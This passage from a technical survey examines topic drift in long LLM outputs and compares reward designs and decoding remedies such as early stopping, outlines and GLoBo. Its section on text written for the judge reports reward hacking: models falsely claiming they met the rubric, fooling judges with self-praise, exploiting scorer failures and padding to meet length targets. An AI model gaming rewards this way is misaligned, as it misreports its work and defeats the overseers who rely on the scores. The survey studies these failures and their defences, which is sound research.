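Larger groups should help with essays as well. In the three-segment report, an outcome reward gives the drifting ending an advantage of 0.03, but a version with an on-task ending that scored 0.7 would have a mean of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.2. Given enough samples of both, training favours the better ending. But judging an essay is much less reliable than testing a program's results. If the judge misses the drift and gives both versions the same score, a larger group won't correct the error.

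### Other rewards for long writing

Most reward training for long writing still gives the whole answer one score. *Writer-R1* (2026), for example, scores each rubric item separately, then divides the total by the maximum possible to get a single number.

*LongWriter-Zero* trains on answers of up to 14,000 tokens and averages the advantages from its rewards for length, writing quality and format. The length reward is 1 inside a target range, which might be 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Below that range, the reward is the essay's length divided by 2,700, and above it the reward falls. Unlike a bonus for every sentence, this reward doesn't encourage endless padding. But a model that runs out of useful material at 1,500 words gets a length reward of 0.56, and can still raise it to 1 by adding 1,200 words of any text.

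Segment rewards are easiest to justify when each segment has its own correct answer. *SD-GRPO* (2026) applies them to long texts about images, such as a series of captions, and checks each part against its own reference. An essay on tariffs has no such reference, so its segments need a judge or a learned reward model. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) uses a learned reward model. In one example, this model gave consistently low scores to repeated sentences, while a token-level model still gave high scores to words in the second repeat. One example is weak evidence, but a score for a complete sentence would plausibly register repetition better than a score for part of a word.

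### Text written for the judge

A relevance reward could teach a model to sound relevant without staying on topic. The drifting part of the tariff answer might begin, "Returning to how a city should set its water tariffs, the Paris Agreement of 2015 asks each country to set a target." The opening words repeat the prompt, but the rest is no more useful than before. A coherence reward has a similar weakness, because a segment can score well by repeating earlier text.

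The closest published evidence concerns models that claim to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed during rubric training that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. By step 600, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so rubric scores could no longer be used to rank the answers in those groups. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier case in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge.

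In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues reproduced such behaviour under controlled conditions by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight experiments with Qwen3-4B, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The score with the bonus kept rising, while the score without it levelled off or fell.

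The bonuses also made the model worse at other writing. After training on instruction-following tasks, it scored 4.4 on WritingBench without a bonus and 3.9 or 4.0 with one. After training on medical questions, it scored 4.1 without a bonus and as low as 3.3 with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model discovers a trick sooner if good answers already tend to contain it. On the instruction-following tasks, exploitation began around step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and around step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. Many good answers restate the question, so a model would probably discover that trick early.

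Some loopholes come from the scoring program. *Writer-R1* assigns a reward of 0.4 when scoring fails or returns no valid scores, so an answer that made the evaluator fail would receive a higher reward than one scored at 0.3. A model can also exploit a length target by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so *LongWriter-Zero* penalises overlap in meaning.

Developers can make such tricks harder. *OPD Before RL* uses a revised prompt that instructs the judge to ignore claims of success and to quote the text that meets each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model can't adapt to a fixed list. Leaving out part of the rubric would be risky with only three criteria, given how much SH-PRM's results suffered without relevance.

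To check whether training has improved relevance, a developer could delete every phrase that merely repeats the prompt or the section title and score the answer again. Most of the gain in the relevance score should remain if training has made the ending more useful, but it should largely disappear if the model has only learned to mention the assigned topic, such as water tariffs, before discussing another, such as climate diplomacy.

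## Preventing drift while the text is being written

A developer who can't retrain a model, or doesn't trust the reward, can still control how the model writes each answer. Most experiments on these controls measured whether the text was true, so they give only indirect evidence about topic drift.

### Stopping early

Stopping the tariff answer after sentence 7 would remove all of its drift and lose nothing useful. The difficulty is finding that point without knowing how the text continues. Spataru and colleagues tried two signals on their Llama 2 biographies. One rule stops the text as soon as the end-of-text token is among the five most probable next tokens. The other compares the biography with alternative versions:

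1. Have the model write three more biographies of the same person.
2. For each sentence of the original, find the most similar sentence in each of the other three. Average the three similarities and subtract the result from 1, so that a high score means little support.
3. Stop before the first sentence whose score is more than 50% higher than that of the opening sentence.

The table compares these rules with reranking, which chooses among several versions of each sentence. The counts of correct and wrong facts are calculated from the published averages, and the last column shows roughly how much computation each method uses relative to ordinary writing.

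| Method | Facts per biography | Supported | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 | 1 |
| Stop on the end token | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Stop on the similarity signal | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 8 |
| Reranking | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 | 40 |
| Reranking and similarity stop | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 | 19 |
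| Stop at the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Stopping the text based on the similarity signal removed about 82% of the wrong facts, but also 54% of the correct ones. Even stopping at the true drift point, which can be found only by fact-checking the finished text, lost 58% of the correct facts. Early stopping therefore makes more sense for a medical answer, where a false statement may do more harm than a missing one, than for a report that has to cover a subject fully.

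These labels count irrelevant facts as wrong, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from better relevance. The similarity signal would probably catch accidental drift. If the three other tariff answers never mentioned the Paris Agreement, sentence 11 would have little support. But if the model habitually moves from reservoirs to droughts, the other answers would contain similar sentences and the signal might not rise.

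Comparing each sentence with the prompt avoids that problem. In the earlier example, the running-sum detector flagged drift at sentence 10 and placed its start at sentence 8. A program that held back its latest sentences could delete sentences 8 to 10 before the reader saw them. This would delay the output slightly and waste the computation used to write those three sentences.

### Choosing between sentences and looking facts up

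For reranking, the model wrote five versions of each sentence. The program discarded any that had already appeared and kept the one with the most support from the other biographies. This produced slightly more correct facts than ordinary writing and about 5.5 fewer wrong ones, so the gain didn't come only from writing less. When the model wrote about 5,000 Wikipedia topics, reranking also improved all four measures of agreement with the real article, while stopping on the end token improved only two.

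Spataru and colleagues also let the model query Atlas, a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. With one question per biography, accuracy was 43.9%, slightly lower than with ordinary writing. With unlimited questions, it rose to 54.4%, but the average biography had only 19.4 facts, and 54 of the 500 had none. Other methods were about 10 points more accurate at a similar length.

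The lookups even caused topic drift. After finishing a biography, the model sometimes began a new paragraph about how to make API calls, which it had used to reach Atlas.

### Writing in parts

Splitting a long job into short ones reduced the loss of faithfulness near the end of summaries. Yang, Yoon and colleagues tested four remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, using Wikipedia texts of 7,000 tokens. BooookScore divides the source into chunks, summarises each one and merges the results. MInference processes long inputs with sparse attention. LongWriter is a version of the model with extra training on long outputs. AdaCAD changes decoding to balance the source against what the model learned in training.

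| Method | Faithfulness, first four fifths | Last fifth | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| BooookScore | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

AdaCAD improved the first four fifths of the summary but left the last fifth unchanged, which made the fall in score at the end larger. Averaged over the whole summary, AdaCAD and BooookScore both scored 0.766, so without a position curve they would have looked equal.

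BooookScore's smaller fall could come partly from spreading errors more evenly. Short summaries also tend to get worse at the end, so each chunk's summary may have a weak ending, and merging would scatter those endings through the text. This can't explain the whole difference, because average faithfulness also rose, from 0.722.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues point out that chunking avoids the problem of writing a long text from a long source instead of solving it. Chunking could also harm relevance. If one chunk is a minor appendix on drought, it gets its own summary whether or not the reader asked about drought. Including the reader's question with every chunk should help, but the experiment measured only faithfulness.

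### Keeping an outline in view

An outline divides the job by subject. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, used one to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words with GPT-3, whose prompt and output together could take up only 1,024 tokens in their setup. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-3 expands a short premise into a setting, characters and an outline of three points.
2. For each point, it writes four passages of 256 tokens.
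3. Before every passage, the program builds a new prompt. This contains relevant background, the outline points already covered, a summary of recent passages, the current outline point and the latest passage word for word.
4. The model writes several continuations. Two classifiers help choose one that fits both the preceding passage and the current outline point.
5. An editing step looks for contradictions about the characters and corrects them.

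Step 3 gives the model the outline again. The current point is always placed just before the latest passage, so it is as close to the next token after 2,000 words as after 200. If a program did this for the tariff answer, it might insert "Current point: how to introduce the new prices" again before the model wrote sentence 8.

Paid raters compared Re3's stories with those of a simpler system that also wrote 256 tokens at a time. They judged 64.0% of the Re3 stories relevant to the premise, against 44.0% of the others. However, once the simpler system's prompt passed 768 tokens, it cut the oldest text, starting with the premise. Part of the 20-point difference may therefore exist only because a model stays closer to a premise that is still in its prompt. Current models have much longer contexts and normally keep the whole prompt.

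Separate comparisons tested Re3 with one part removed:

| Part removed | Relevant without it | Relevant with full Re3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 50.7% | 63.7% |
| Choice among continuations | 42.7% | 63.3% |
| Editing | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Choosing among continuations seems to have mattered at least as much as planning. Removing the plan also removed the rebuilt prompts, so this test can't separate the effect of having an outline from the effect of repeating it.

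Repeating the outline helped at least one story recover from drift. The outline began with Shannon traveling to the 19th century and meeting Jaxon. The story instead opened with Shannon hurrying to meet a friend, Hannah, and introduced Jaxon as Hannah's partner, but later passages returned to the planned plot. Other stories left out parts of their outlines.

DOC (2023) added finer control of the outline, and many systems have since followed the same approach. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared four of them with three plain baselines, all running on the same DeepSeek model. The four systems' outlines scored 3.55 to 4.36 out of 5, and the baselines' scored 2.76 to 3.03.

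The finished texts showed no such advantage. On a 10-point relevance scale, the best outline-led system, SuperWriter, scored 4.9 and a single call to the model scored 4.8. The other three systems scored 4.1 to 4.6. Each average covers only nine texts, and the scores varied by more than a point.

The test also put the systems at a disadvantage. Song gave them existing texts to work from instead of instructions, and left out important parts of some systems, such as SuperWriter's refinement stage. The same model wrote and graded everything. The result is weak evidence against outlines, but it is a reason not to assume the 2022 gain carries over to newer models.

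### When the outline itself is wrong

A mistake in the outline can carry over into the text. Suppose the third point for the tariff answer is "Drought and international climate policy". The program would show the model that point before every passage of the last part, and a classifier that compared passages with the point would rank text about the Paris Agreement higher. With Re3's settings, one bad point affects four passages, or about 1,000 tokens. Checking the outline against the prompt before drafting would take far less computation than checking the finished text.

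After writing has begun, research can also show that the plan was wrong. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) lets a model expand, contract or revise its outline as it gathers evidence for a report. On DeepResearch Bench, the complete system scored 48.27 out of 100. The score fell to 43.09 without revision and to 44.72 without contraction. It fell to 41.73 when the model could only expand the outline, and in some of those runs the outline kept growing until the computing budget ran out.

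When the model couldn't revise the outline, citation accuracy fell less, from 62.20 to 58.11. The paper's explanation is that the evidence still supported the claims it was retrieved for, even though those claims were badly chosen. A report can therefore have accurate citations and still follow a poor plan. Every version had an outline, so these tests measure the value of revising one. The main score covers overall quality as well as relevance.

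### Shortening the context

If earlier mistakes encourage new ones, removing them from the context should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this on their running-total task by keeping only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma 3 12B performed well.

This works because the latest total contains all the information needed to calculate the next one. In most essays, the last few sentences don't contain everything needed to write the next one. If a program kept only the last two sentences of the tariff answer, the model's context at sentence 10 would include reservoirs and droughts but not the question about tariffs. The simpler system in the Re3 comparison shortened its context in much the same way, and its stories were less relevant. A safer version would keep the prompt, the outline and a summary of the earlier text, as Re3's rebuilt prompts largely do.

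Sinha and colleagues also asked models to check their previous totals at every turn. Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Changing the next-token probabilities

A program can also adjust logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If "Finally" has a probability of 0.2 after sentence 7, adding 2 to its logit raises the probability to about 0.65.

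*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called GLoBo to make models finish long documents with many sections. Once a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for the end of a sentence or line and then raises the probability of the next section's title. If neither comes within about 100 tokens, it raises the probability anyway. Until the last section, it also blocks the end-of-text token and closing phrases such as "I hope these...".

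When asked for 100 sections, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 445 words on average without GLoBo and 15,651 with it. A judge gave both versions 86.7% for quality. GLoBo slowed generation from 20.4 tokens per second to 18.2, but the longer text added far more to the total computation. In a small blind test, people rated how well the text followed instructions at 5.2 out of 10 without GLoBo and 8.4 with it, but the instructions covered length and structure as well as subject.

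He, Yang and colleagues argue that GLoBo also prevents a kind of drift inside the model. They averaged the hidden states over short windows of text and calculated the cosine similarity between each window and the one at token 100:

| Token | With GLoBo | Without GLoBo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Like the word-overlap score for drift, this measure doesn't take the prompt into account and can give repetitive text a good score. The regular section titles might also keep the states similar. The unmodified model usually stopped after about 445 words on the 100-section task, so its values at 10,000 tokens can't describe a typical answer.

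Sections with assigned themes would give a better test. He, Yang and colleagues tested ordinary models on these and other local constraints. In documents of 500 sections, 100 of which had a constraint, no model met the constraint in more than 40. Some of the shortfall came from models that stopped early, so a drift study would need to count missing sections separately from off-theme ones.

GLoBo blocks the end-of-text token until the output reaches the requested length. This is the opposite of early stopping and could itself cause drift, because the model would have to continue even if it had nothing useful to add after sentence 7. The method is easier to justify when the user has asked for a fixed set of sections and there is enough material for each.

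*Idea-Gated Transformers* adjusts the logits according to what the model is likely to write about next. A second output predicts which words will appear within the next 20 tokens. If it gives word $w$ a probability of $p_w$, the word's logit $z_w$ becomes approximately

$$z'_w = z_w + \max(0.5 \ln p_w,\; -2)$$

A word with $p_w = 0.2$ loses about 0.8, and no word loses more than 2. The limit keeps a wrong prediction from ruling out a good word.

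In the experiment, this output was added to Mistral 7B and trained together with small adapters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 7.78 on human-written text, compared with 8.08 with adapters alone. That is an improvement in predicting human writing, but it doesn't show that the model stays on topic when it continues its own text.

The evidence on drift comes mainly from two ambiguous openings. After the first, the gated model kept to animals, while the ordinary model turned to Batman. After the second, "The bank collapsed because the current flow was", the gated model continued with bank deposits and liquidity. The paper presents this as a success, although a riverbank would fit the opening at least as well.

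The paper also reports that the gate cut the probability of "Batman" by 95%. With a maximum penalty of 2, the largest possible cut is about 86%, so the 95% figure doesn't match the published settings.

The gate might stop a sudden jump, such as the one from bats to Batman, but it is less suited to gradual drift because it predicts only about one sentence ahead. After sentence 7, it could well predict words about reservoirs and drought, and so favour sentences that lead away from tariffs. Gating adds no decoding steps, but strong gating increased the risk of repetition, which the paper recommends controlling with a repetition penalty.

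### Relevance, information and cost

The sizes of these effects aren't comparable, because the experiments used different models, tasks and measures.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Evidence on relevance | Information lost | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity stop | Supported facts rose from 44.6% to 67.6% | None separate from truthfulness | 54% of correct facts | About 8 times ordinary writing |
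| Sentence reranking | Supported facts rose to 53.3% | None separate from truthfulness | Little | About 40 times ordinary writing |
| One outside lookup | Supported facts stayed near 44% | None separate from truthfulness | Little | About 3 times ordinary writing |
| Chunking and merging | Late fall shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0 | None, faithfulness only | Unknown | One call per chunk, plus merging |
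| Re3 | Relevant stories: 64.0%, against 44.0% | Direct human ratings | Some outline points | Several calls per passage |
| Newer outline-led systems | Relevance: 4.9 at best, against 4.8 | Direct, but tiny and self-graded | Unknown | Usually several extra calls |
| Outline revision | Report score rose from 43.09 to 48.27 | Part of an overall score | Unknown | Repeated planning during research |
| Shorter history | Running totals stayed accurate for longer | None | Everything outside the window | Less context to process per turn |
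| GLoBo | Instruction rating rose from 5.2 to 8.4 | Mixed with length and structure | None by design, but it may add padding | 11% slower, with much longer text |
| Idea gating | Perplexity fell from 8.08 to 7.78 | Mainly two chosen examples | Unknown | Extra training, no extra decoding steps |
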